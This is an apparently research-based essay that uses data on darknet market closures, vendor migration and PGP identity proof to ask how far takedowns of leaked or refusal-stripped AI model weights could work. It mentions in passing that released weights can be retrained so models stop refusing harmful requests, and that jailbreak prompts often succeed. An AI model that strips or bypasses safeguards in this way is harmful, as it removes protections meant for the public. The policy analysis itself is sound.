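# What darknet market takedowns predict about suppressing leaked or jailbroken model weights

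## What are darknet markets and open model weights, and what would suppression mean?

A darknet market is a hidden website where many independent sellers trade mostly illegal goods, usually for cryptocurrency. The first modern one, Silk Road, opened in 2011 and dealt in drugs. Police closed it in 2013, and other markets took its place, some also selling weapons, false identity papers and stolen card numbers. Police have kept closing markets since. Anyone with the right software can read the markets' pages, so researchers have recorded listings, prices and customer reviews before and after closures.

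AI developers and governments face a similar suppression problem with model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes an AI model work. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission. Some weights have leaked. Developers publish many more on purpose, and other people then alter some of them so that the models stop refusing harmful requests. If a court or a website removes such a file, the supply may shrink, or the file may soon reappear under another name. Darknet market closures raise a similar question, and there is more than a decade of data on them. How well they predict the effect of removing weights depends on how closely a market resembles a file and on what counts as success.

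### How a darknet market works

Darknet markets run on Tor, a network that encrypts traffic and passes it through a chain of relays, which makes a site and its visitors very hard to trace. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021) studies Agora and Evolution, the two dominant markets of 2014 and 2015, and compares their layout to that of eBay and Amazon. Each listing gives the price, the country the parcel ships from, and the rating and past sales of the seller, usually called a vendor.

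*Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) describes how a customer buys drugs on Agora. The customer puts a listing in a shopping cart, and the site checks that they have enough money on deposit. The market then holds the payment in escrow. The customer sends a postal address, encrypted so that only the vendor can read it, and the vendor posts the goods in disguised packaging. When the parcel arrives, the customer marks the deal as complete and can leave a review, and the market releases the money to the vendor. If the customer never reports back, the market pays the vendor automatically after a few weeks. Some vendors refuse escrow and want the money before the parcel arrives.

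No court will enforce a darknet market sale, and the buyer cannot reverse a cryptocurrency payment, so buyers rely on the vendor's record. *How Cybersecurity Behaviors affect the Success of Darknet Drug Vendors* (2025) treats accumulated feedback scores as the main source of trust between buyers and vendors.

The scores are stored on the market's server, so they are lost when the market shuts down, but a vendor's cryptographic key survives. Vendors use PGP ("pretty good privacy"), a common encryption program, to create a public key, which they publish, and a matching private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The holder can also sign messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signature against the public key. A vendor who opens an account on a new site can therefore prove that they are the person customers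 dealt with on the old one. Eschenbaum and Liebert used the same keys to follow vendors from market to market.

That matters because markets often shut down. Eschenbaum and Liebert cite a count of 88 markets between 2011 and 2015, most of them tiny and short-lived, with a few large ones handling most of the trade for a year or more. Some end in a police raid, as Silk Road did. Others close voluntarily, as Agora did after its operators announced in August 2015 that they were going offline over security worries. Others end in an exit scam, in which the operators disappear with their users' money. Escrow makes this possible, since the operators control every wallet on the site. In March 2015 Evolution, then the largest market and known for its professionalism, stopped letting users withdraw funds and blamed technical trouble. Within a week its operators had disappeared with roughly 130,000 bitcoins,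 worth about $34 million at the time.

Exit scams are useful for research because they close a market without police involvement, which helps separate the effect of losing a site from the effect of fearing arrest. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) covers both exit scams and police closures and finds only a temporary effect on trading volumes.

### Weights, derivatives and hubs

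A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model produces. When a developer keeps them private, the public can use the model only through a hosted service, which is a website, bot or interface that runs the model without giving users the weights. The developer can then watch for misuse, ban customers, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model.

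The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for download and no longer has those powers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says the loss is permanent, because people can copy the file, pass it on and run it on private machines that nobody monitors. Open weights differ from open source, which by its standard definition requires an account of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with one. The missing data makes little difference to someone who only wants to run or alter the model.

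Most people get these files from a model hub, a website that hosts them for download. The largest is Hugging Face. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of 1.86 million models there and drew their family trees. At the root of each tree is a base model, which its developer trained from scratch. Everything below it is a derivative, a model that someone made from another model's weights, and there are several ways to make one:

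- A finetune is the result of further training on new examples, which changes the weights themselves.
- An adapter, often of a type called LoRA, is a small add-on file that changes what the base model produces. It does nothing without the base.
- A compressed ("quantized") copy stores each number less precisely, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Its behaviour stays close to the original's.
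- A merge blends the weights of two or more models.

One of the trees starts from Granite 3.1, an IBM language model that had 146 derivatives when the researchers took their snapshot. Eighteen came directly from IBM's file, five of them finetunes and thirteen compressed copies. Only two of these, both finetunes, had descendants of their own, but the tree already ran to five generations, and a person using a model from the fifth generation has a file that IBM never handled.

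People who redistribute models are common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt and repackage other developers' models. Some of them simply re-upload what others made.

The hub has kept growing, and Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. The most prolific family is Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A Hugging Face report of August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number of Qwen derivatives on the hub at 151,448, with around 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day. Alibaba gave a figure above 300,000 in a statement reported by Fortune (2026), so even the size of a single family is uncertain by a factor of two. The great majority of models on the hub have nothing to do with harm. The most downloaded one in Laufer and colleagues' data detects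 explicit images, presumably for moderators.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models matters for suppression because it determines how long a leaked closed model would offer anything that a lawful download does not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. Mozilla estimated the gap at 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

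Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because a month had passed without a better open model appearing. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

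Other tests show longer lags. AISI found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives six to seven months as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they can see. All these figures compare open models with closed models already available to the public. A thief inside a laboratory might take a stronger, unreleased model, and a lawful substitute for it would take longer to arrive.

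### What there is to suppress

"Leaked or jailbroken weights" covers files that pose rather different problems.

Leaked weights are model weights that became available against the developer's will. The developer wants the copies removed, and at first no model that can be lawfully downloaded is as good. The leaked model loses this advantage as open models catch up, so keeping copies scarce for even a few months could be worthwhile.

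A refusal-stripped model, which users often call "uncensored", is made from a model that the developer released on purpose. Developers usually train such models to decline harmful requests, but AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. The original model normally stays on the hub, so people can still use it to make another stripped version if one is deleted.

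Other derivatives are built for a harmful purpose, such as finetunes and adapters for producing sexual images of children. Because their makers have added something the base model lacked, a deleted file may be harder to replace, though a small adapter can take little compute to train. The categories overlap, since a model built for fraud may also have had its refusals removed.

A "jailbreak" usually means a prompt that gets an unaltered model to answer a request it would normally refuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that skilled attackers with ten attempts got past models' safeguards about half the time. A company that hosts a model can respond by adding a filter or retraining the model. With "jailbroken weights", the model file itself has been changed so that the model answers a plain request, and the developer can't repair the copies that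 people already hold.

### What would count as success

The strictest measure of suppression is whether any copy still exists. Once a few thousand people have downloaded a file, suppression will almost certainly fail by this measure. Even if it succeeded, nobody could confirm it without inspecting every private disk.

Another measure is the time, skill, money and hardware that an ordinary person needs to find the file and get it running. A takedown can increase that effort even if every private copy survives. Visibility may matter, because downloads are extremely uneven. When Longpre and colleagues excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, they removed about a million of the 1.88 million models on the hub but only 2.4 percent of the downloads. Removing a popular file still might not reduce use, because its users could switch to the next one on the list. The hardware needed for a given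 level of performance is also falling, whatever the hubs do. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best AI systems within a year.

People ultimately care about how much harm is done with the file, which is the hardest of these outcomes to observe. The link is well documented for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, where Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. Even there, measuring the file's effect would mean taking the harm that occurs while it circulates and subtracting the harm the same people would have done with the next best tool. Extra effort may deter casual users but not determined ones, so whether harm falls depends on which group was causing it.

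Research on darknet markets mostly tracks sales, prices and vendors, which do not correspond exactly to any of these measures. A fall in sales suggests that buying has become harder or more frightening, but it does not show how many people drugs have injured.

### Deterrence, disruption and displacement

Deterrence reduces an activity by making people expect punishment. Criminologists usually distinguish the punishment's certainty (how likely it is), severity (how heavy it is) and speed (how soon it follows). The expected penalty is certainty multiplied by severity, so a ten-year sentence with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught amounts to less than four days. Many people will give it even less weight if the trial is years away. Deterrence depends on what would-be offenders believe, so an arrest deters other people only if they hear about it.

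Disruption makes the activity harder, slower, more expensive or less trusted, whether or not anyone goes to prison. An exit scam is an example of disruption alone. A police raid can both disrupt and deter, since seizing the server disrupts the market and arresting the operator may deter others. The two are easier to separate with model weights, where a hub that deletes a file disrupts its distribution, while a prosecutor who charges the uploader is attempting deterrence.

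Either approach can lead to displacement, the reappearance of the suppressed activity in another place, form or time. A vendor may open an account on a rival market, switch to selling by private message, or wait a month and start again. A deleted model may reappear on another website, or through a hosted service that lets people use it without downloading the file. Migration is the narrower case of identifiable users or sellers moving from a closed site to another. PGP keys let researchers observe migration directly, but they are less useful for tracking displacement as a whole, because a newcomer with a new key can take over the trade of a vendor who quit. Displacement does not by itself mean that a takedown failed, since the activity that returns may be smaller or harder for an ordinary person to reach.

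## How far does illegal trade fall when police close a market?

Darknet markets don't publish financial accounts, so researchers estimate total trade from listings, customer reviews and payments in Bitcoin's public ledger. Estimates of how long a closure reduces trade range from a few days to most of a year, in large part because these sources measure different things.

### Silk Road and its successors

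The FBI closed Silk Road in October 2013. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) uses customer reviews to estimate sales before and after the closure. Many markets, including Silk Road, required a review for every order, so the reviews are a rough record of sales. The researchers copied the pages of 35 markets, 1,908 times in all, and analysed 16 of those markets. They matched each review to the item's price at about that time and added up the prices.

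Vendors who run out of stock often raise the price so high that nobody will buy, sometimes to millions of dollars, because deleting the listing would also delete its reviews. Counting even one such price could have greatly inflated the sales total, so Soska and Christin discarded extreme values.

The program also missed pages because the sites often went down while it was copying them. A single pass over Agora caught fewer than half of its reviews. The researchers estimated how many were missing with a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one pass records 600 reviews and a second records 500 from the same period, 300 of which also appeared in the first. The first pass then caught about 60 percent of all reviews (300 of 500), so there are probably about 1,000 in total. After ten or more passes, coverage approached or exceeded 90 percent.

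The sales estimates are still a lower bound, because a customer who orders five of an item leaves one review and counts as one sale. But they look fairly accurate. In September 2014 the administrator of Silk Road 2.0, the best-known successor, told an undercover agent that the site sold about $6 million a month, and later corrected this to $8 million. That is roughly $200,000 to $250,000 a day, very close to the estimate from reviews.

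By this measure, the original Silk Road was selling about $300,000 of goods a day in the summer of 2013. Soska and Christin have no data for the days around the raid, so they can't say how far trade fell at first. By the time their measurements resumed, a rival called Black Market Reloaded had picked up a large part of the lost sales. That market and Sheep Marketplace, where traders had also moved, both closed within weeks, and several newcomers failed quickly. But by late January 2014, total sales were far above their level before the raid, less than four months earlier. They later reached as much as $650,000 a day.

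Silk Road had been close to a monopoly, so this is strong evidence that a raid on one site does not end the trade, but weaker evidence that the raid did not reduce it. Online drug sales were growing fast, and might have grown faster without the raid. There is no unaffected market to compare against, because customers who lose one market move to others and change sales there too. Researchers have to compare trade with its earlier level, and when trade is growing, a return to that level still leaves it below where it would have been.

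### Operation Onymous

On November 5, 2014, police from the United States and 16 European countries closed several markets at once in Operation Onymous and arrested 17 people, including the administrator of Silk Road 2.0. *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, 2017) covers five large markets from 41 weeks before the operation to 21 weeks after it. Police closed three of them: Silk Road 2.0, Cloud Nine and Hydra (not the much larger Russian market that later used the name). Agora and Evolution stayed open.

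Weekly reviews had been rising until the operation. They then fell for nine weeks, including on Agora and Evolution, which suggests that the raids frightened people whose own market was still running. Growth resumed in the first week of January 2015, and weekly reviews soon rose well past their old peak, with Evolution receiving about 72 percent of them. Many dealers retired, or at least stopped using their old names, and new dealers joined the surviving markets more slowly until the new year.

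New dealers arrived more slowly after the raids, which counts against some researchers' argument that raids help darknet markets by giving them publicity. Sales did end up higher than before, but Décary-Hétu and Giommoni could not separate a delayed publicity effect from the growth that was already under way.

They also expected little change in prices, and found little. An influential theory of drug enforcement treats policing like a tax, because dealers who face more risk charge more and customers then buy less. After Onymous, the average weekly price change stayed well below 2 percent, and if anything prices dipped slightly. The remaining dealers may have had too much competition to charge more, or may have wanted to keep their customers. They could also have kept the price the same and put less of the drug in each parcel, which the listings would not show.

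The price measure is incomplete too, because it only tracks each listing's price from week to week. If the cheapest dealers quit and the more expensive ones stayed, customers would pay more on average even if no listing's price changed.

Soska and Christin studied the same operation and found that total sales recovered to more than half of their earlier level within weeks. They took this as a sign that the markets had withstood Onymous quite well, but it also means that perhaps nearly half of sales were still missing some weeks after the raids. They estimate that markets needed two to three months after a big shock to return to their usual mix of products, which fits reasonably well with the nine-week fall in reviews.

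Both timings are approximate because Décary-Hétu and Giommoni relied on incomplete copies of the markets, which an independent researcher had made between zero and four times a week. The gaps ruled out a formal statistical test, so they judged the effect from trends smoothed over three weeks. Their follow-up also stopped in March 2015, the month of Evolution's exit scam.

### The nine-day recovery

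Recovery time is much shorter when measured from Bitcoin payments. Bitcoin's ledger records every transaction by address, but one person may have hundreds of addresses. The analytics company Chainalysis groups addresses that appear to belong to the same user and works out which groups belong to known markets. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, by Abeer ElBahrawy and colleagues, uses Chainalysis data on 31 markets between June 2011 and July 2019, covering 133 million transactions among more than 38 million users.

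Twenty-four of the markets closed: twelve through exit scams, nine through police raids and three voluntarily. After each closure, total volume across all the markets dropped, then recovered within an average of 9 days (median 3). Despite the closures, weekly volume grew from 2014 until the end of 2018, when it began to decline.

The nine-day figure depends heavily on what counts as recovery. ElBahrawy's team used an indicator that stock traders use to spot changes in momentum. It takes two running averages of weekly volume, one over 12 weeks and one over 26, both weighted toward recent weeks. The 12-week average minus the 26-week average shows whether trade has lately been rising or falling. The indicator then compares that difference with its average over nine weeks, and the researchers counted an upward change after a closure as a recovery.

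An upward turn in the indicator means that the decline has eased, which can happen without trade returning to its earlier level. If weekly volume fell from $100 million to $60 million and stayed there, the shorter average would drop first, the longer one would slowly catch up, and the indicator would eventually turn upwards. Weekly figures smoothed over several months also seem too coarse to date a recovery to within three days.

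The closed markets varied greatly in size. AlphaBay, which police shut in July 2017, had handled $1.1 billion in incoming and outgoing payments. House of Lions, which police shut a week later, had handled about $1,700. Closing House of Lions could not have noticeably reduced total trade, yet an average across closures gives it the same weight as AlphaBay. Many of the closures also happened close together. Police shut three markets on November 5, 2014, and four closed in July 2017, so the 24 closures provide fewer than 24 separate tests.

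Payments are also an imperfect measure of sales. A customer whose market has closed may deposit money with a new one days before buying anything, and the deposit counts as volume immediately. *Dark Ending*, by Wang, Arief and Hernandez-Castro, describes a shift among markets from Bitcoin to Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who paid whom and how much. When buyers switch to Monero, their trade disappears from Bitcoin data even though it continues. This problem has grown since the study, and it could explain some of the decline from late 2018.

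If the nine-day figure were right, a closure would reduce trade very little. Suppose a raid removes 40 percent of all darknet trade and the loss shrinks evenly to zero over nine days. The average loss during that time is 20 percent, so the markets lose 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 days of normal trade, or about 0.5 percent of a year's trade. If the loss took nine weeks to fade, as the reviews after Onymous suggest, the markets would lose 12.6 days, or about 3.5 percent of a year's trade.

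The difference affects what police could achieve by closing markets repeatedly. To keep trade 20 percent below normal all year, they would have to close a market of that size every nine days in the first case, which is impossible. In the second case, they would need about six closures a year. That is a lot, but the total for 2019 came close if exit scams and voluntary closures are included.

### A run of closures in 2019

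Dream, then the largest English-language market, announced in March 2019 that it would close at the end of April. German police shut Wall Street Market in April, Nightmare's operators disappeared with users' money in July, and Italian police closed Berlusconi in September. Two more markets closed in November.

Roderic Broadhurst's team at the Australian National University tracked the supply of fentanyl and other opioids on darknet markets. According to the Canberra Daily, the researchers began with eight markets in January 2019 and added four more as others closed. The Area News reported that they identified more than 4,100 opioid vendors over the year. By the end of December, only one of the original eight markets, Empire, was still active.

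The first closures did little to reduce opioid listings. The Australian Institute of Criminology's research summary, *New research reveals the impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability*, reports that total opioid listings rose after Dream closed, as its vendors spread out to other sites. Wall Street had carried most of the fentanyl listings, and when police shut it, vendors again moved elsewhere. Total opioid listings dropped significantly only after the closure of Berlusconi, which had grown large on trade from the markets closed earlier.

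*Impact of darknet market seizures on opioid availability* reports that most effects were short-lived, but that closures, especially police seizures, reduced the supply of opioids and raised their prices. Some vendors switched from fentanyl to other drugs. The rise in prices contrasts with what followed Operation Onymous. One likely reason is that it is easier to make one drug scarce than all drugs, particularly when few markets carried fentanyl in quantity and some had begun to ban it to avoid attention from police.

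These results are based on listings, which are easy to count but a poor guide to sales, because they are also easy to post and many never sell anything. Soska and Christin found that the average listing on Evolution brought in $85 a day in early July 2014, but only $19 by September, after many new vendors had arrived. Judging the market's growth over that period by its listings would have overstated it more than fourfold.

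Counts of listings also depend on which sites a researcher can reach. NDARC, Australia's National Drug and Alcohol Research Centre, recorded 86,424 drug listings across the English-language markets it watched on March 28, 2019, and 22,089 a week later. The count fell 74 percent because attackers were flooding Dream with traffic and NDARC's program could no longer read the site, which had not yet closed. The other markets together gained only about 3,800 listings that week, compared with the 68,000 that Dream had held.

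In January 2020 NDARC counted an average of 54,900 listings a week, 25 percent fewer than a year earlier, even though it was monitoring seven markets instead of six. Listings had therefore not fully recovered after a year with at least six large closures. Sales may have recovered, though, since fewer listings can serve the same number of customers.

Richard Downing, who oversaw the US Justice Department's computer crime section, concedes in Bitcoin Magazine's *Following wave of shutdowns remaining darknet markets fill the void again* that police probably won't stamp out the markets. He hopes instead that closures will affect "how quickly they come back and how strongly they come back". Broadhurst's results give that hope some support, since the markets seem to have become less able to absorb a closure as the ones that traders had moved to also closed.

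### Hydra, the hardest test

A market's users can recover quickly from its closure only if they have a good alternative, and many of Hydra's users had none when police closed it in 2022. Hydra served Russian-speaking countries and took more than 75 percent of all darknet market revenue in 2020, according to CoinGeek's *Darknet market revenue hit an all time high in 2020*. Its sellers arranged for drugs to be hidden near the buyer, who then went to collect them, whereas sellers on English-language markets posted parcels. A customer in Russia would have found it hard to replace this service with a vendor who posted parcels from western Europe.

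German authorities shut Hydra on April 5, 2022, and seized its servers and about €23 million in Bitcoin. Wang and colleagues report that investigators feared this would not stop the group behind the market, because they had trouble identifying its members. The seizure was therefore closer to pure disruption than Onymous had been.

Average daily revenue across all darknet markets fell 89 percent, from $4.2 million just before the closure to $447,000 just after it, according to Chainalysis figures quoted in The Record's *Darknet market revenue plummeted to $1.3 billion in 2022*. Annual revenue fell from $2.6 billion in 2021 to $1.3 billion in 2022, according to Chainalysis totals reported by CoinDesk (2023).

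These figures allow a rough estimate of the lost trade. If the markets took in $4.2 million a day from January 1 until the seizure, they had earned about $395 million of the year's $1.3 billion by then. The other $905 million, spread over the remaining 271 days of 2022, averages $3.3 million a day, about four-fifths of the old rate. The markets would then have lost the equivalent of about 55 days of trade, thirty times as much as in the nine-day example.

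Measured against 2021, when revenue averaged about $7.1 million a day, the markets lost half a year's trade in 2022. The Hydra seizure can't explain all of that loss, because revenue just before it was only $4.2 million a day and may already have been falling. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February may also have disrupted trade. The estimate of 55 days' lost trade is probably closer to the seizure's effect, though it is also based on the assumption that trade would otherwise have held steady.

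English-language markets are the closest thing to a comparison group here, because language and delivery barriers kept most of Hydra's customers from using them. The same Australian monitoring programme, Drug Trends, found no statistically significant change in drug listings between February 2022 and January 2023 (*Australia Cryptomarket bulletin January 2023*, 2023). The slump therefore seems to have occurred mainly in Hydra's own region, though the comparison is loose because the slump was measured in money rather than listings.

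The markets that replaced Hydra already existed, but they had to compete for its customers. Many went first to a small market called OMG!OMG!, which CoinDesk reports took over half of all darknet market revenue in May. Attackers then flooded it with traffic, and it lost the lead to two rivals, Mega and Blacksprut. Blacksprut was later attacked too. Darknet markets are known to have hired hackers against one another, so competing markets may have caused some of the disruption after Hydra's closure. They also used ordinary advertising, including OMG!OMG!'s name on a building in Moscow.

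Within several months the three had largely filled the gap left by Hydra, according to No BS Bitcoin's *The Fall of Hydra Market*, which estimates Hydra's revenue at $3 million to $4 million a day. Annual totals recovered more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Market Revenues Rebound but Sector Fragments* puts the 2023 total at $1.7 billion, with Mega first at more than half a billion dollars and a newer market, Kraken, second. Kraken overtook Mega in 2024, when Kraken's revenue rose 68 percent to $737 million and Mega's fell by more than half, according to Digital Money Box's *Russia's 'Kraken' Darknet Market Crypto Sales Soar 68% as Global Trade Falls*.

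CybersecAsia's *US$2.6bn of crypto funds were poured into the Dark Web in 2025* (2026) reports nearly $2.6 billion in payments to darknet markets in 2025, about the same as CoinDesk's figure for 2021, before allowing for inflation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* gives a separate estimate from the analytics firm TRM Labs that payments connected with darknet markets rose 20 percent in 2025. Payments grew even though police seized Archetyp, a large drug market, that year, and another, Abacus, closed in July.

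The data support the conclusion that closing Hydra, a dominant market with no ready substitute, cut trade by nearly nine-tenths at first and that recovery took many months. The annual totals are not precise enough to show that the closure held trade down for more than three years. Published totals differ in which sites they include, and some add shops that sell stolen card details. Analysts also keep identifying markets' wallets long after the year has ended, so the most recent total tends to rise later. TRM Labs expects its 2025 figures to rise in this way.

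### Whether a raid does more than an exit scam

Markets close so often without police action that any effect specific to raids is hard to isolate. By January 2020, 57 of the 63 markets that NDARC had monitored were closed. Of the 21 more recent closures that Wang and colleagues list, ten were exit scams, six were voluntary and five were police takedowns. If raids did nothing more than remove a website, they would add only modestly to the disruption that operators already cause.

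*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* pools all closures when it measures recovery and leaves a proper comparison of raids and scams to later work. Two events on Silk Road 2.0 offer the best clue to how they differ. After a huge theft in early 2014 destroyed users' confidence, the market's sales fell until April, but its competitors' sales did not. Operation Onymous reduced activity even on Agora and Evolution, which police had not touched. A raid may therefore lead people to avoid all markets, at least for a couple of months, rather than just the one affected, as with a theft.

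Other evidence makes the difference look smaller. Soska and Christin found that cannabis took a larger share of sales, at times as much as half, after four separate shocks: two police operations, the theft from Silk Road 2.0, and the closure of Black Market Reloaded together with the Sheep scam. They suggest that people turned to cannabis because the penalties are lighter. That explanation makes more sense after a raid than after a theft, which doesn't change anyone's risk of prison, so the shift may reflect general nervousness or which vendors reopened fastest.

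Police seizures also reduced opioid supply more than other closures did in the 2019 results, but the order of the closures makes the comparison hard to interpret. When Dream Market's operators retired, most of the other large markets were still open, so its vendors could move to them. Several of those markets had closed by the time Italian police shut down Berlusconi Market, and an exit scam at that point might have reduced supply just as much.

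## Who moves to another market, and how do they keep their customers?

When a darknet market closes, its users lose their accounts, any money they had on deposit and the ratings that told buyers whom to trust. To carry on, they need to find out where other users are going. Vendors also have to convince old customers that they are the same people, then collect ratings again on the new site. Some users drop out, and they differ from those who carry on.

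### Choosing a new market

Vendors and customers each want a market where there are many of the other, so users do best if they all move to the same place. In the closures that *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* covers, a single market took in 66 percent of migrating users on average during the first week, and only 4 percent of users moved to more than one. That market's share of all darknet trade began to rise two days after a closure and levelled off around the sixth day at 27 percent, more than double its earlier share.

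The largest surviving market was the most common destination, but it was the main destination after only 41 percent of closures. That figure excludes Russian markets, which few users of other markets moved to, probably because of language and distance. Users also tended to move to markets that already shared users with the closed one. The market with the most shared users became the main destination after 36 percent of closures, and the markets with the second and third most did after 32 percent each. Police could therefore list three likely destinations before closing a market, but would often be wrong about which one users would pick.

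Users can check independent websites and forums to see which markets are online and which ones people suspect of fraud. *Open Secrecy* (Ladegaard, 2020) reports visitor numbers for a site that tests whether markets are working. In the week after police closed Silk Road 2.0, the site received about 6,300 visitors a day, compared with about 1,300 expected from its earlier traffic.

Vendors also watch one another. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* (Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues, 2022) tracked 979 vendor names across 17 markets that sold goods such as bank details and forged documents. It compared the month before and the month after police seized DarkMarket, one of the largest darknet markets, in January 2021. It recorded a link between two markets whenever a vendor on one began selling on the other. The number of links rose from 95 to 122, out of 272 possible.

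Vendors tended to follow routes between markets that others had taken in the previous four weeks, perhaps because they saw familiar names on a market as a sign that it wasn't a scam or a police trap. Ouellet and colleagues expected vendors to rely on one another more after the seizure, but found no evidence that they did.

The extra links don't prove that DarkMarket's vendors moved to other markets, since a link also forms when a vendor opens a second shop without losing the first. The researchers' program also failed to copy all of DarkMarket in the three weeks before the seizure. They asked 360 vendors for interviews and got one complete interview and one partial. One of the two vendors was not worried about closures: "i have plenty of backup storefronts already active".

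A Swedish case suggests that vendors with more sales move sooner. Flugsvamp 3.0 specialised in drug shipments within Sweden until its administrators closed it on October 30, 2021, citing security reasons. A successor, Flugsvamp 4.0, opened three days later, but there were persistent rumours of fraud, and most vendors chose Archetyp, a German-run market. Waldner and Moeller (2024), in *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors*, studied 83 of the Swedish vendors and found that those with more sales per day tended to have moved earlier. Vendors with fewer sales lose less income by waiting to see where the others go.

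The sales figures come from Archetyp itself, so vendors who arrived early may have sold more partly because they had fewer Swedish rivals at first. But Waldner and Moeller also read forum discussions from the time, which support the view that well-known vendors drew others after them.

### Proving an old identity

A vendor who appears on a new market under a familiar name could be an impostor or an undercover police officer. PGP signatures solve this problem, but vendors rarely used them this way before the FBI closed Silk Road. About two-thirds of Silk Road's vendors published keys, according to Soska and Christin, and customers used the keys mainly to encrypt their addresses. In 2011, forum members suggested several other ways to check an identity, such as messaging the person on the market itself.

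After Silk Road was taken down, its discussion forum stayed online for several months, probably because it ran on different servers, and vendors used it to post signed messages with their new contact details. Based on earlier activity, Ladegaard expected about 8 signed posts a day in the first week after the takedown, but counted about 104 a day. On the forum of Silk Road's only established competitor, the forecast was less than one a day and the actual number was 30.

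Staff at the new markets checked identities too. When one well-known Silk Road vendor joined Silk Road 2.0, someone else had already taken their username on its forum. A staff member posted a message encrypted with the vendor's public key, and the vendor proved their identity by decrypting it. The vendor later earned at least $447,500 on Silk Road 2.0 and about $310,000 more on Evolution and Agora. In two forum threads alone, staff verified at least 138 vendors from the original Silk Road.

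Ladegaard argues that the raid strengthened the drug trade by pushing vendors to adopt a system that helped them survive later closures. In *The Thriving Dark Web*, an HKU Bulletin article on his 2025 book, he goes further and says that catching one market "doesn't really matter anymore".

The surge in signing came within days of the Silk Road raid, which supports the first claim. But Ladegaard accepts that vendors might have developed such a system anyway, and signing also jumped after a theft and after the exit scam at Sheep Marketplace. That scam came only two months after the raid, so vendors would probably have learned the same lesson soon even without the raid. The second claim is too strong for a market like Hydra, whose closure cut trade for months.

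### Whether a reputation moves with its owner

A signature doesn't put a vendor's old ratings on the new site, so buyers have to know or look up the vendor's history and decide whether it still counts. *Reputation transferability across contexts* (Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter, 2020) tested whether buyers still count it by linking seller accounts on three markets, Abraxas, Agora and AlphaBay. The data covered more than 7,500 accounts and 2.5 million reviews over three years. Sellers who brought a reputation from an earlier market had an advantage over newcomers.

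The sellers who kept their identity when they moved were mainly successful ones, with many sales and high ratings. This makes the advantage harder to interpret, because experienced sellers also have suppliers, regular customers and practice at getting parcels through the post, which would help even if no buyer checked their old ratings. A seller with poor ratings has good reason to start again under a new name, and would then look like a newcomer in the data.

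Norbutas and colleagues suggest that transferable reputation helps the drug trade recover quickly and concentrates it among a few sellers. It also gives vendors a reason to treat customers honestly when their market may not last, because they can use their record on the next one.

A proven identity may matter less for sharing files than for selling drugs. Ladegaard points out that people who download pirated media risk little by using an unknown source, so uploaders rarely need to prove who they are. If the same is true of model weights, a redistributor who loses an account would have less to rebuild than a drug vendor, and a stranger could take over more easily.

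### How many vendors carry on

Ladegaard's *Crime displacement in digital drug markets* (2019) identifies at least 84 former Silk Road vendors who were still selling on Silk Road 2.0 almost a year after the first site closed. They made up about 15 percent of its vendors and took in $6.14 million there over the year. The count leaves out anyone who changed names or quit before data collection began.

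Researchers can trace more vendors after the next closure, that of Silk Road 2.0. Of the 573 vendors who made sales there in its last 19 days, Ladegaard found 388, or 68 percent, trading on Agora, Evolution or both. The other 185 did not continue on either market under the same name.

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni had reached a very different result for the same police operation. They estimated that only 8 percent of vendors on the seized markets had registered on new ones 12 weeks later. Ladegaard suggests that the results may differ because their sample included additional markets and they relied on irregular copies of pages.

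Definitions may also explain some of it. A Silk Road 2.0 vendor who had opened an Agora account months before the raid would have continued trading without registering anywhere new. Many leading vendors had accounts on several markets and lost only one of them when a market closed. The 909 vendors with accounts on both Agora and Evolution made most of the sales across the two markets, even though 2,843 others used only one.

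The number of alternative markets also varies. Ladegaard counted 19 available markets before Operation Onymous and 12 after it, and the number took about six months to recover. When police closed AlphaBay and Hansa in July 2017, the count fell from 26 to 17 and was still 17 almost eleven months later.

### Buyers hold the markets together

Vendors are easier to study because they advertise, but customers may matter more to the recovery. In *Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (2023), Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues analysed 40 million Bitcoin transactions involving 31 markets between 2011 and early 2021. They classified users as buyers or sellers from their payments, for example by whether they received much more than they sent. They then looked for people who used several markets at once, since they connect the markets and can quickly shift trade between them.

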